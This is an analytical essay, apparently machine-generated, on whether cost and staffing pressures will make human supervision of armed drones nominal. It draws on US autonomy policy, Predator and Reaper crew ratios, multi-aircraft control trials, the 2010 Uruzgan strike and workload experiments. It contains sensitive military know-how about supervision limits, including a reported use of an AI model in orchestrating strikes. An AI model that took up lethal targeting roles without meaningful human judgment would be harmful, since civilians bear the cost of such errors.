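# Whether cost and manpower limits will make human control of lethal force nominal

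## The dispute and how to recognise nominal supervision

Human control of lethal force is the principle that a person, and not a machine alone, decides whether a weapon strikes. Armed forces word this principle differently. In the United States, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

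Human control costs money because drone operators need pay, training and replacements for the next shift, while armed drones are getting cheaper and forces are buying more of them. Some critics therefore expect supervision to become nominal. They think the rule will stay the same while each operator gets more vehicles to watch, until the operator's approval no longer affects anything. Others, including officials who wrote the American policy, hold that directives, legal reviews, doctrine and personal accountability set a floor, meaning a minimum of people, time or attention that a rule protects against cuts. The evidence comes from drone units, weapons offices and targeting staffs, and also from warships and airliners, whose owners were cutting crews long before drone swarms were available.

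### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe a person's role in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, defined three of them. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it picks targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it picks targets and fires without any human input.

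The Pentagon has its own names for nearly the same things, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the equivalents. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, so a human is in the loop. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If its operator can watch it and halt an engagement, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, and the human is on the loop.

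These labels describe how a weapon is used at least as much as the weapon itself. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, is normally under an operator's direct control. When more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the Phalanx to show that a person can exercise judgment by choosing the mode. A newer weapon, the Altius drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its operator must still make the final call to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that appears in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). So a force that wants to save on operators can change a setting or a standing order instead of buying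 a new weapon.

The phrase "human in the loop" is also a less reliable sign of human control than it sounds. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that people find it reassuring to locate themselves in or on the loop. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, would like officials to stop using the phrase for autonomous weapons, because it wrongly implies that someone watches continuously at the tactical level. The directive does not contain the phrase, and Horowitz says that the drafters left it out on purpose. Yet in June 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, cited the directive to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz is right about the text, because the standard calls for judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander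 can exercise that judgment well before the weapon finds its target.

### What makes supervision nominal

Supervision is nominal when the person assigned to approve or stop attacks lacks the time, information or attention to change the outcome. In 2012, Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because human supervision of them was so limited. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, wrote that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense.

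Horowitz and Scharre, who both had a hand in the American policy, offer a usable test in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They looked at how forces use existing weapons and identified three components of control: operators make informed and conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, well enough for effective control. The test is useful even though the US government rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which Horowitz says implies a degree of supervision that many ordinary guided weapons never had. If any of these conditions is unmet, an operator with a button is only a nominal supervisor.

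A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without any change in the rule. Suppose one operator supervises 12 armed drones, and each drone proposes a possible target every ten minutes. The operator then receives 72 requests an hour and has 50 seconds for each if they do nothing else. With 24 drones, they have 25 seconds. If checking a request properly takes 40 seconds, the operator can do it with 12 drones but not with 24, even though a named person still approves every strike.

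Nominal supervision is hard to recognise from outside. A record of 99 approvals in 100 requests is equally consistent with an operator who approves requests without checking them and a careful operator using an excellent targeting system. Better evidence would be the time spent on each decision compared with the time a proper check takes, what the operator could see on the screen, whether refusals ever stopped an attack, and how often operators catch errors that a tester has planted.

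Nominal supervision also differs from a deliberate choice to have no supervision after launch. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that flies where radio links fail. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for its target with image-recognition software and cannot be recalled. Nobody claims to be supervising the missile at that stage. The arrangement may be reckless, but the human decision came earlier and may have been a real one.

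There is disagreement about how much an earlier decision can count as human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a committee of academics that favours arms control for robots, describe a "wider loop" view, which they associate with the Dutch government. On this view, commanders exercise the required control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this overly permissive. The more planning counts as control, the harder it is to treat a cut in operators as a loss of control, and if planning alone is enough, a force could remove every operator and still meet the requirement.

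### The argument for erosion

One side of the dispute holds that cost will make human supervision nominal. *Vehicles per operator* means the number of uncrewed vehicles that one person supervises at once, so a higher figure means fewer people for the same number of vehicles.

1. People are the costly and scarce part of a drone force.
2. Vehicles keep getting cheaper, so a force can afford many more of them.
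3. Each operator therefore gets more to supervise, and vehicles per operator rises.
4. One person's attention is finite.
5. The rule's wording still counts as met, since a person still has the job of approving or stopping attacks.

Supervision then becomes nominal, and nobody has had to repeal anything.

The premises about cost and numbers come mostly from people who want more drones. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, predicted in CNAS's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) that autonomy would let one person control several vehicles and so bring more combat power "with the same number of personnel". Anduril advertises teams of low-cost systems under a single operator. Critics supply the other premises. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* argues that people who supervise autonomous machines get bored and tune out. An interviewee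 in Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that ambiguous wording serves whoever is deploying the systems. The broadest current statement of the fear is in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which warns of a standard of civilian protection that "drifts downwards through practices that accept limited human judgment". Budgets are only one of the things that could make such practices habitual.

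In *A human touch*, Dan Saxon (2016), a scholar at Leiden University College, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that autonomous technology will keep getting faster, that the pull of military necessity and advantage will grow with it, and that the American standard will end up "ineffective and irrelevant". This is separate from the argument from cost, though people often group the two together. It would hold even for a force with unlimited money, because ten more operators do not help if an engagement is over in two seconds.

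The weak step in the erosion argument is from more vehicles to too little attention, because it assumes that the attention each vehicle demands does not fall as fast as the number of vehicles rises. If better software halves that demand, an operator with twice as many drones is no worse off. Scharre also expected the work itself to change, with operators controlling a large swarm as a whole because nobody can steer each element. An operator who sets the task and limits for fifty aircraft makes fewer decisions than one who approves fifty shots. The number of vehicles per operator does not show whether making fewer decisions means having less control, so a rise in that number does not by itself prove the critics' case.

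### The argument for floors

The opposing case has this form:

1. The law of war binds everyone who uses force, whatever the budget.
2. Reviews stand between a weapon and the battlefield. A legal weapons review checks, before a weapon's use, that the use would not be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review, the approval of top Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding.
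3. Doctrine and training standards fix how crews do the work and how many people they need.
4. Commanders and operators answer for errors, which gives them a reason to refuse a workload that makes errors likely.

Cuts therefore stop at the floor.

Horowitz is the clearest advocate of most of this position. He describes the reviews as a checklist built from rules that already bind every weapon, and says that a person authorises every use of force and answers for it. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 directive, committed the Department of Defense to using all weapons with autonomous features "in a responsible and lawful manner". Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the directive, finds that it sets at least one hard limit, barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

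However, that limit applies to the weapon and does not specify how many people must watch it. Of the four premises, the one about doctrine has the least support in the American policy, which calls for adequate doctrine and training but does not specify a number of people. Critics also challenge the other premises. Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that nobody has said what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides, and that officials can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

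More important, the two sides are often defending different things. Horowitz's floor is that someone can always be held to account, while the critics are asking about attention at the moment of attack. Both can be right about the same strike, because a commander may be fully answerable for an attack that an overloaded operator approved without looking. Holding the commander accountable protects the operator's attention only if the commander expects to be blamed for the overload.

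Some who care about the floor want it written into statute. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would oblige the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that puts the human at the centre of decisions about force. A statute would be harder to rescind than a directive, but the draft still does not define "appropriate", so it would do little to prevent erosion through reinterpretation of that word.

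### Four pressures that look alike

Supervision can weaken for at least four different reasons, each of which would need a different remedy, though people tend to blame cost.

The simplest case is lack of money, where the force could find the people but will not pay for them. The Pentagon's new drone organisation shows how strong this motive can be. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November 2026 that Vincent obtained. In it, the project's leaders give the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on an attack or a defence than the enemy loses by it. That mission does not require fewer supervisors, but it makes salaries an obvious place to look for savings.

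A shortage of people is different because a bigger budget can't produce trained operators within a month. The same memo set 4 December 2026 as the target date for directing the services on career fields for robotics, but new career fields take years to relieve a shortage.

Wartime tempo means that targets appear, or attacks come in, faster than people can deal with them. NOTUS cites reports that the AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds across all the staff involved. Extra staff help with that volume, but not with speed, which is Saxon's subject, or with jamming, which cuts the link between a drone and its operators however many there are.

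The last pressure is a political choice to cut oversight because leaders think it excessive. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", ordered agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also promises rigorous oversight, so it does not by itself show that supervision will shrink. But it justifies the changes by the need to adopt AI faster, not by a shortage of money or staff.

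A rough way to tell the pressures apart is to imagine doubling the personnel budget. Supervision would recover quickly if it had weakened for lack of money, and after some years if trained people were scarce. The extra money would change very little if engagements were too fast for anyone to supervise or if leaders did not want the oversight.

### Four questions for each case

The two arguments predict different things, and four questions bring the difference out.

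1. Did the rule name a number? "Two pilots" is a number, and anyone can see when one is missing. "Appropriate" is not, and the US government has described it as a deliberately flexible term. If the erosion argument is right, rules without numbers should give way first, and quietly.
2. Who could waive it? A waiver is an official permission to depart from a rule that stays in force. A floor that the official under pressure can waive alone is weaker than one that needs an outside regulator or a legislature. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review, but since the defence act for 2026 Congress must hear of it.
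3. Did practice change? The rule's text is poor evidence either way. Practice can slip while the text stands still, and it can also be stricter than the text, as with a drone that could attack alone but waits for an operator's consent.
4. Was cost the cause? Supervision may have declined for one of the other three reasons, in which case the decline is real and the argument from budgets has still not explained it.

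The floors side needs cases in which somebody tried to cut staff to save money and a rule stopped them. A rule that nobody has tested in this way is weak evidence of a floor, however firmly it is worded. The erosion side has to show that operators have lost the ability to change outcomes. An increase in the number of vehicles per operator is only a reason to check whether they have.

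## US Predator and Reaper crews and the plan to give one pilot several aircraft

The MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper are armed drones that US Air Force crews fly by remote control, mostly from bases in the United States. They are a good first test of the erosion argument because the Air Force had both strong pressure to give each pilot more aircraft and the means to do it. The number of daily patrols rose fivefold between 2006 and 2016, there were too few pilots for much of that time, and from 2006 the Air Force had equipment that let one pilot fly four Predators at once. One crew for each aircraft was still the normal arrangement when officers described a new trial in 2024, although the erosion argument implies that the number of aircraft per operator should have risen.

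### The people behind one patrol

The Air Force long measured its drone flying in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps one aircraft in the air almost continuously for 24 hours, including the flight to and from the target area. Each patrol requires about four aircraft, according to *Air Force* (2014), an audit of drone staffing by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

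Three people fly the mission at any moment. The pilot, an officer, controls the aircraft, and an enlisted sensor operator works the camera and other sensors. The third is a mission intelligence coordinator, who keeps the other two informed about threats and the area below (Clausen, *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*). A separate crew near the war zone handles take-off and landing. Imagery analysts at other bases watch the same video and send the crew their interpretation. According to a Department of Defense article, these analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun when they zoom in.

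All of these jobs run in shifts. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists ten pilots, ten sensor operators and ten mission coordinators for flying the mission, plus four pilots, four sensor operators and 55 maintainers for launch and recovery. It also lists 30 people in the video crews, 12 in signals intelligence, and leaders and other support staff. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, an Air Force spokesman put the total at about 170 people for one Predator or Reaper patrol. The Global Hawk, a large unarmed reconnaissance drone, needed about 260, about 160 of them imagery analysts.

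A lower figure comes from General Herbert Carlisle, then head of Air Combat Command, which trains and equips most of these crews. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Enterprise* (Carlisle, 2016), he told a Senate subcommittee that almost 8,000 airmen worked solely on Predators and Reapers, which were then flying 60 patrols a day. That is about 133 people per patrol. The figure is probably lower because it excludes some analysts who also handle intelligence from elsewhere.

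On either figure, the ten mission pilots are a small part of the staff, and they were not the only bottleneck. The Air Force capped its patrols at 65 partly because budgets were tightening. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act*, Michael Donley, then the service's civilian head, also attributed the cap to drones collecting far more data than analysts could fully use. Giving each pilot more aircraft would have made that problem worse.

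### A target of ten crews and no minimum

The crew ratio is the number of crews a force plans for each patrol. For the Predator it was 10:1, and the Air Force applied the same ratio to the Reaper. Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought this was too high, so the Air Force did a study in 2008. The study recommended 9:1, but the Air Force kept 10:1. By 2014, Air Force headquarters staff were telling GAO that even 10:1 was probably too low, because the study had left out launching and recovering aircraft, flight-safety evaluations and other necessary work.

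Actual staffing was lower than the Air Force's numerical target. GAO found that crew ratios had ranged from 7:1 to 8.5:1, and Air Force officials said they had at times dropped to 6:1. The Air Force warned in its own instruction that too low a ratio reduces combat capability and harms flight safety. As of 2014, however, it had not set a minimum ratio, and GAO recommended that it do so.

Reducing the crew ratio from ten crews per patrol to six gives each crew more hours, not more aircraft to watch. A week has 168 hours, so ten crews sharing one patrol each spend 16.8 hours a week at the controls, while six crews each spend 28. Briefings, training, paperwork and leave have to fit around those hours. Carlisle described the resulting schedule as ten-hour days, with six days of flying in a row, a day of other duties and then two days off.

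Training suffered most visibly. One unit that GAO examined flew about 19,600 hours of combat missions in fiscal year 2013 but only about 940 hours of training missions. Crews with too little training may well make worse judgments about targets, which would weaken human control even if each crew flew the same number of aircraft. Staffing figures alone cannot show whether that happened.

The Air Force sometimes cited the crew ratio when it refused regional commanders' requests for more patrols than its crews could sustain. The Joint Staff, which settles such disputes between commanders and the services, overrode some of these refusals. Nobody had to grant a waiver, because officials who wanted more patrols were free to reject the Air Force's argument.

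By early 2015 Carlisle was calling the situation intolerable. In a memo described in Stars and Stripes' *Report general warns that drone crews are overstretched*, he wrote that staffing was below 8:1 and that this violated a "red line". The Verge Today's *Air force drone fleet breaking point pilot shortage*, relaying a Daily Beast report on the memo, gives 8.5:1 as the level Carlisle would accept in an emergency, which would mean that staffing was already below his minimum.

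When the Air Force ran short of drone crews, the Pentagon cut the number of patrols rather than give each pilot more aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Relief Plans* reports that Defense Secretary Ash Carter approved a cut from 65 patrols to 60, and the Air Force assigned some of the pilots this freed to train new ones. This is awkward for the argument that manpower limits will erode human control.

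According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Air Force*, the service's chief of staff turned the old 10:1 target into a minimum on 30 November 2015, and a manpower standard formalised it in March 2017. But the service was still short of crews. Carlisle told the Senate in March 2016 that the regular Air Force had only about 80 percent of the drone pilots it required. In 2020 GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* still called for a comprehensive way to track whether the Air Force was recruiting and keeping enough people to give crews planned time away from combat.

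Lack of money explains little of this shortage of trained people. The initial course for a drone pilot cost about $65,000, while the equivalent stage of training for other pilots cost an average of $557,000. The Air Force had pulled instructors out of its schools to fly combat missions, which met immediate demand but slowed the supply of new pilots. Senior officials would not restrain that demand, which made the shortage worse.

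### One pilot and four Predators

The Air Force had also been working for years on having one pilot control several drones. *One Man, Many Robots*, published by Military.com, describes a 2003 test in the California desert in which one pilot operated three small drones at once. In 2005 a Pentagon roadmap called for research into the conditions under which a single pilot "would be allowed to control multiple airborne" drones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) took up that question in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. They wrote that the military wanted to reduce manning by reversing the usual ratio of several operators to one vehicle.

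The result for the Predator was the Multi-Aircraft Control system. Testers at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew two Predators together and then four, and a senior officer welcomed the system as a "quantum leap", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship*. Colonel Tanner expected it to bring concentrated firepower to a battlefield as well as save manpower, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. Dumboski (2006), in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, reported that the system became operational in March 2006 and that its first mission in a war zone supported operations in Iraq.

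The system let one pilot fly four Predators by keeping three of them on undemanding tasks. The pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the others circled near targets that were not moving much. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, who watched through its camera, so four Predators needed five people at the controls instead of eight, not counting intelligence coordinators.

This also limited the savings. If the arrangement had worked around the clock, ten pilots could have sustained four patrols instead of one. That would have saved 7.5 pilots per patrol, less than 5 percent of the roughly 170 people each patrol required. But the Air Force was short of pilots in particular. In December 2013 it had about 230 fewer than the 1,600 it said it needed. Across 65 patrols, multi-aircraft control would on paper have freed almost 490 pilots, enough to cover the shortage twice.

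In May 2009 the Air Force chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said that the service wanted its drone pilots to fly more than one aircraft at a time. SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants* (2009), which carried the story, noted that the Air Force was still flying one Predator with one crew from one control station. That was three years after the new system had become operational. The same month, the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* set out a vision of increasingly automated drones and a "leaner, more adaptable and efficient air force".

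Multi-aircraft control did not become normal practice. By 2014 the Air Force was calculating its needs at ten pilots for every patrol, a figure that assumes each pilot flies one aircraft. An official explanation of why the practice faded is hard to find, so any account of the cause is partly inference. A prohibition is an unlikely reason, because the Air Force had declared the system operational, used it in a war and then, through its most senior officer, asked for more of it.

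Cummings and colleagues divide drone control into three nested tasks: keeping the aircraft stable, navigating, and managing the mission. An operator who has to attend to stability has little attention left for the other two tasks, and a failure in stability disrupts both. The researchers link numerous Predator crashes to operators who got these priorities wrong, at a time when a crew normally flew only one aircraft. They proposed automating stability and navigation so that the operator could concentrate on the mission. A console that lets one person send commands to four aircraft does not necessarily automate those tasks.

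The other difficulty is that an aircraft that needs little attention can come to need all of it. Suppose each of four Predators needs the pilot's full attention 10 percent of the time, and that these moments are independent. Two or more will need it at once about 5 percent of the time. If each needs full attention 30 percent of the time, the figure is about 35 percent. A pilot might manage four aircraft watching buildings, but probably not four supporting separate groups of soldiers, since any group may come under fire and the same attack might involve several of them. Some of the Air Force's most valued work was supporting soldiers in this way.

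### What one crew missed in Uruzgan

Nine months after Schwartz called for pilots to fly several aircraft, an attack in Afghanistan showed how much could go wrong when a pilot flew only one. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province. A special forces commander on the ground believed they were insurgents coming to reinforce fighters near his unit. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported that the strike killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12.

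The convoy had plenty of observers. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) recounts that a Predator crew in Nevada tracked it for three and a half hours, while video screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and the special operations unit on the ground also followed it. The Predator crew did not fire. Their role was to tell the ground commander, who could not see the vehicles, what was in them.

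The fullest account of what the crew and screeners saw is Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction from the inquiry's file. At 5:34 in the morning the pilot and sensor operator thought they saw a rifle, and the screeners reported a possible weapon. Two minutes later the screeners typed that at least one child was near one of the vehicles, and by 5:38 they were reporting two children. The sensor operator did not believe it, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot then told the ground unit of two "possible" children.

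Three minutes later, the crew thought they saw someone being bundled into the back of a truck. The screeners had just reported a man helping a child into one of the vehicles, though it is impossible to know whether both were describing the same event. Without consulting the screeners, the pilot told the ground unit that the men might be using human shields. When the travellers stopped for dawn prayers, the sensor operator took that as a sign that they were Taliban.

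In the findings it released, the military blamed inaccurate reporting by the Predator crew, who ignored or played down evidence that the convoy was not hostile, and the failure of command posts to analyse the situation properly. U.S. Air Force (2010) likewise pointed to problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making. The released findings do not list information overload as a cause, although the crew had to follow grainy infrared video, the radio, their own intercom and a window of typed messages from Florida. The commander of the screeners' unit said that tracking several vehicles and dozens of people needed "more eyes on the mission", and the team there doubled up every position.

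The timeline supports the official reading, at least for the crew. They received the report of children promptly, discussed it, and had hours to check it. But they weakened the warning before passing it on because it did not fit what they already believed. More time per aircraft would not obviously have helped. The ground commander decided to attack without sufficient information about the target, which is one of the requirements of Horowitz and Scharre's test.

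The night shift at the special operations command post in Kandahar is a closer example of understaffing making supervision nominal. The officer on duty usually monitored eight to ten operations at once, although this was the main one that night. The major who would normally have held the post was away helping to plan a larger operation, and the replacement, a captain, had been there for three weeks with little training. The remaining senior officers were asleep, and the captain did not wake them, although the director of the operations centre thought the situation had met the criteria for doing so. The command posts did not consult a military lawyer either. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, described the captain's role as "a pretty passive kind of watching".

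The manpower problem was outside the cockpit, so counting vehicles per operator would not have revealed it. The wake-up criteria were a kind of minimum safeguard, since they entitled the ground commander to the judgment of someone more experienced in a dangerous situation. They failed because they depended on an inexperienced officer to recognise the danger.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers over the civilian deaths, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers. A letter of reprimand usually, in effect, ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McChrystal also ordered changes to training and asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew. The penalties give some support to the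 view that commanders answer for errors, since they reached people who had not fired a weapon. But they came after the deaths, and McChrystal's published measures did not set a minimum level of experience for the night shift.

Holder (2022), in *Compliance trap*, uses the Uruzgan strike to object more broadly to relying on the law of war for protection. This reliance assumes that civilians are safe enough if forces break the law less often, and that any harm from a lawful attack is acceptable. In Holder's view, this is detached from how forces comply in practice. The Uruzgan crew discussed the rules on proportionality and on telling civilians from fighters, but they regarded the judgment as mainly the ground commander's problem, even though they controlled much of the information he had to base it on.

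None of the published findings on the Uruzgan strike mentions multi-aircraft control, and crediting the strike with ending it would oversimplify. The strike does show how much attention a single convoy could require. A full flight crew and a reinforced team of screeners were occupied with one aircraft and three vehicles, and they still misidentified the convoy. If the pilot had also been responsible for three other Predators, those aircraft would have had to fly without the pilot's attention.

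### The special operations trials

Air Force Special Operations Command revived the idea with better software. In March 2023 its commander, Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, described a project called Adaptive Airborne Enterprise, in which Reapers would release swarms of small drones for surveillance and perhaps strikes. Defense One (2023) reported that the project aimed to reduce the number of people controlling such a swarm to one. The Aviationist's *U.S. AFSOC Demonstrates Simultaneous Control Of Three MQ-9A RPAs* (2024) describes the next two steps as a single crew flying several Reapers, and then a single crew controlling drones of different types, from hand-launched models up to the Reaper.

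On 6 December 2023, a pilot and a sensor operator at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico flew three Reapers for about 30 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Six days later, their wing launched two smaller drones from a Reaper in flight and added a crew member to control them. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI demonstrates A2E concept with AFSOC* (2024), the three-aircraft flight used government-owned software that lets a standard crew control several drones from an existing ground station.

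In 2006 four Predators had four sensor operators, but in 2023 three Reapers had one. The earlier system reduced only the staff needed for flying, which software can increasingly do. The later one also reduced the staff watching the video, the work that matters most for deciding whether the people on the screen are fighters. One operator may cope if the three cameras are covering one slow-moving scene, but it is difficult to see how one person could properly watch three separate convoys like the one in Uruzgan.

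The half-hour flight over New Mexico cannot establish whether a crew could make targeting decisions while controlling several aircraft. The 919th Special Operations Wing described the flight as experimental, and the published accounts cover control of the aircraft but do not indicate that the crew had to make decisions about targets. As of late 2026, the trials do not appear to have changed how ordinary Reaper squadrons work.

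Both episodes suggest that the Air Force kept one aircraft per crew mainly because the technology did not free enough of the crew's attention, not because a rule required it. The Air Force fielded shared control in 2006 and tested it again in 2023, apparently without needing permission to depart from a rule. It does set a minimum of ten crews per patrol, which would be more than it needed if each crew flew three patrols. But its own chief of staff set that minimum, and a later chief could presumably revise it if the software proved good enough.

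The price of the aircraft may also have helped preserve their crews. In May 2026 Major General Christopher Niemi, then leading the Air Force's planning for future forces, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a Reaper with a full set of sensors costs up to $50 million. He had just approved requirements for a successor, after the United States lost 24 Reapers in its campaign against Iran. A second pilot costs little compared with losing an aircraft that expensive. Cost is a much weaker reason to keep the crew of a drone that its owner can afford to lose.

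## Experiments with one person supervising many vehicles

Since the early 2000s, researchers have run many experiments, mostly in simulators, on how many vehicles one person can supervise. The results range from one vehicle to more than a hundred. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks participants were given, and very few experiments required anyone to judge whether a target was legitimate.

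### Fan-out and utilisation

*Fan-out* is the number of vehicles that one person can serve. It depends on how long the person can leave each vehicle alone before its performance becomes unacceptable (neglect time) and how long the person then needs to put it right (interaction time). Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the standard formula:

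fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The 1 stands for the vehicle the person is attending to while the others run by themselves. Researchers still use the measure. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, describes it as a way to estimate the maximum number of drones one person can control.

*Utilisation* is the share of time an operator spends on tasks that need attention. It reaches 100 percent at the fan-out number, but Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 percent of the time.

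If each armed drone requires an engagement decision every 20 minutes and a proper decision takes 90 seconds, each drone needs the operator's attention for 90 of every 1,200 seconds and can be left alone for the other 1,110. Fan-out is therefore 1,110 ÷ 90 + 1, or about 13.3. Thirteen drones would take up 1,170 of every 1,200 seconds, or 97.5 percent of the operator's time. To stay below 70 percent, the operator can supervise at most nine.

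Suppose the fighting picks up and each drone requires a decision every ten minutes. Fan-out falls to 6.7, and the 70 percent limit falls to four drones. An operator who still has nine would face 810 seconds of decisions in every 600 seconds. So a force that sets its staffing in a quiet month can end up with nominal supervision in a busy one, even if no operator is assigned more drones.

These calculations also assume that requests arrive one at a time. If two drones raise a decision at the same moment, the second waits 90 seconds before the operator looks at it and three minutes for an answer. If requests arrive at random, an operator with nine drones who is busy with one of them has about a 46 percent chance of getting another request before finishing, and with 13 drones the chance is about 61 percent. A queue means missed targets or rushed decisions when weapons need approval to fire, and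 a weapon that fires unless someone stops it may fire before anyone has looked.

### Problems that operators do not notice

Cummings and Mitchell thought the standard formula too optimistic because it leaves out the delays that people introduce. They had 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest version gave the operator a table of times and targets. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone did a calm session, with seven events that forced them to change the plan, and a busy one, with 13.

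Dealing with a drone took 81.5 seconds on average, and drones that had to queue waited an average of 35 seconds. The longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, came when the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so these times do not carry over directly, but unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting time in both sessions.

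Cummings and Mitchell add such delays to the interaction time in the formula. In the example above, an average delay of 60 seconds per request would cut fan-out from 13.3 to 8.4. When they used the delays from their own busy sessions, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. Even the version that left the operator only a veto had a 36 percent drop. The worst results came from a version that warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

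Each version had only three participants, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The kind of delay matters more to the dispute about human control. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else at the time. Utilisation would therefore have looked low when supervision had failed, and a force that checks only whether its operators are busy would miss these failures.

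### Watching vehicles and running their missions

One of the highest early figures for missiles per operator comes from a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain, in which operators redirected Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reports that each operator could handle up to 12. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and their speed and limited fuel left operators little to do beyond choosing goals.

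That review compares the missile study with others from the same period. Operators could handle four or five drones when they had to approve each of the software's proposals and still do some of the navigation. They could handle eight to 12 only when the software did more of the work, either by navigating without help or by acting unless the operator objected. These figures are almost 20 years old, and current software could take over much more. The figures also aren't based on a common error rate, because in most of the studies expert observers judged whether the operator's performance was acceptable.

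Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. They separated monitoring whether the drones were working properly from managing the mission and the payload (the camera and other equipment on board), which other researchers had often treated as one task. In the first experiment, five operators only had to monitor the drones. With a paper checklist, they needed about five minutes to check each one. After the researchers improved the displays and automated some of the checking, an operator could monitor up to 15 drones. When operators had to manage the mission and the payload, the limit was three. With more than three drones, teams generally did better than one person, except when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped.

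A force could therefore truthfully report that one person can supervise 15 drones, even though that person might be unable to run more than three missions. Deciding whom to attack is also harder than managing a camera.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The most ambitious trial took place at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, tested whether one person could direct a large mixed swarm of small drones and ground robots through a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes without qualification that one person can supervise such a swarm.

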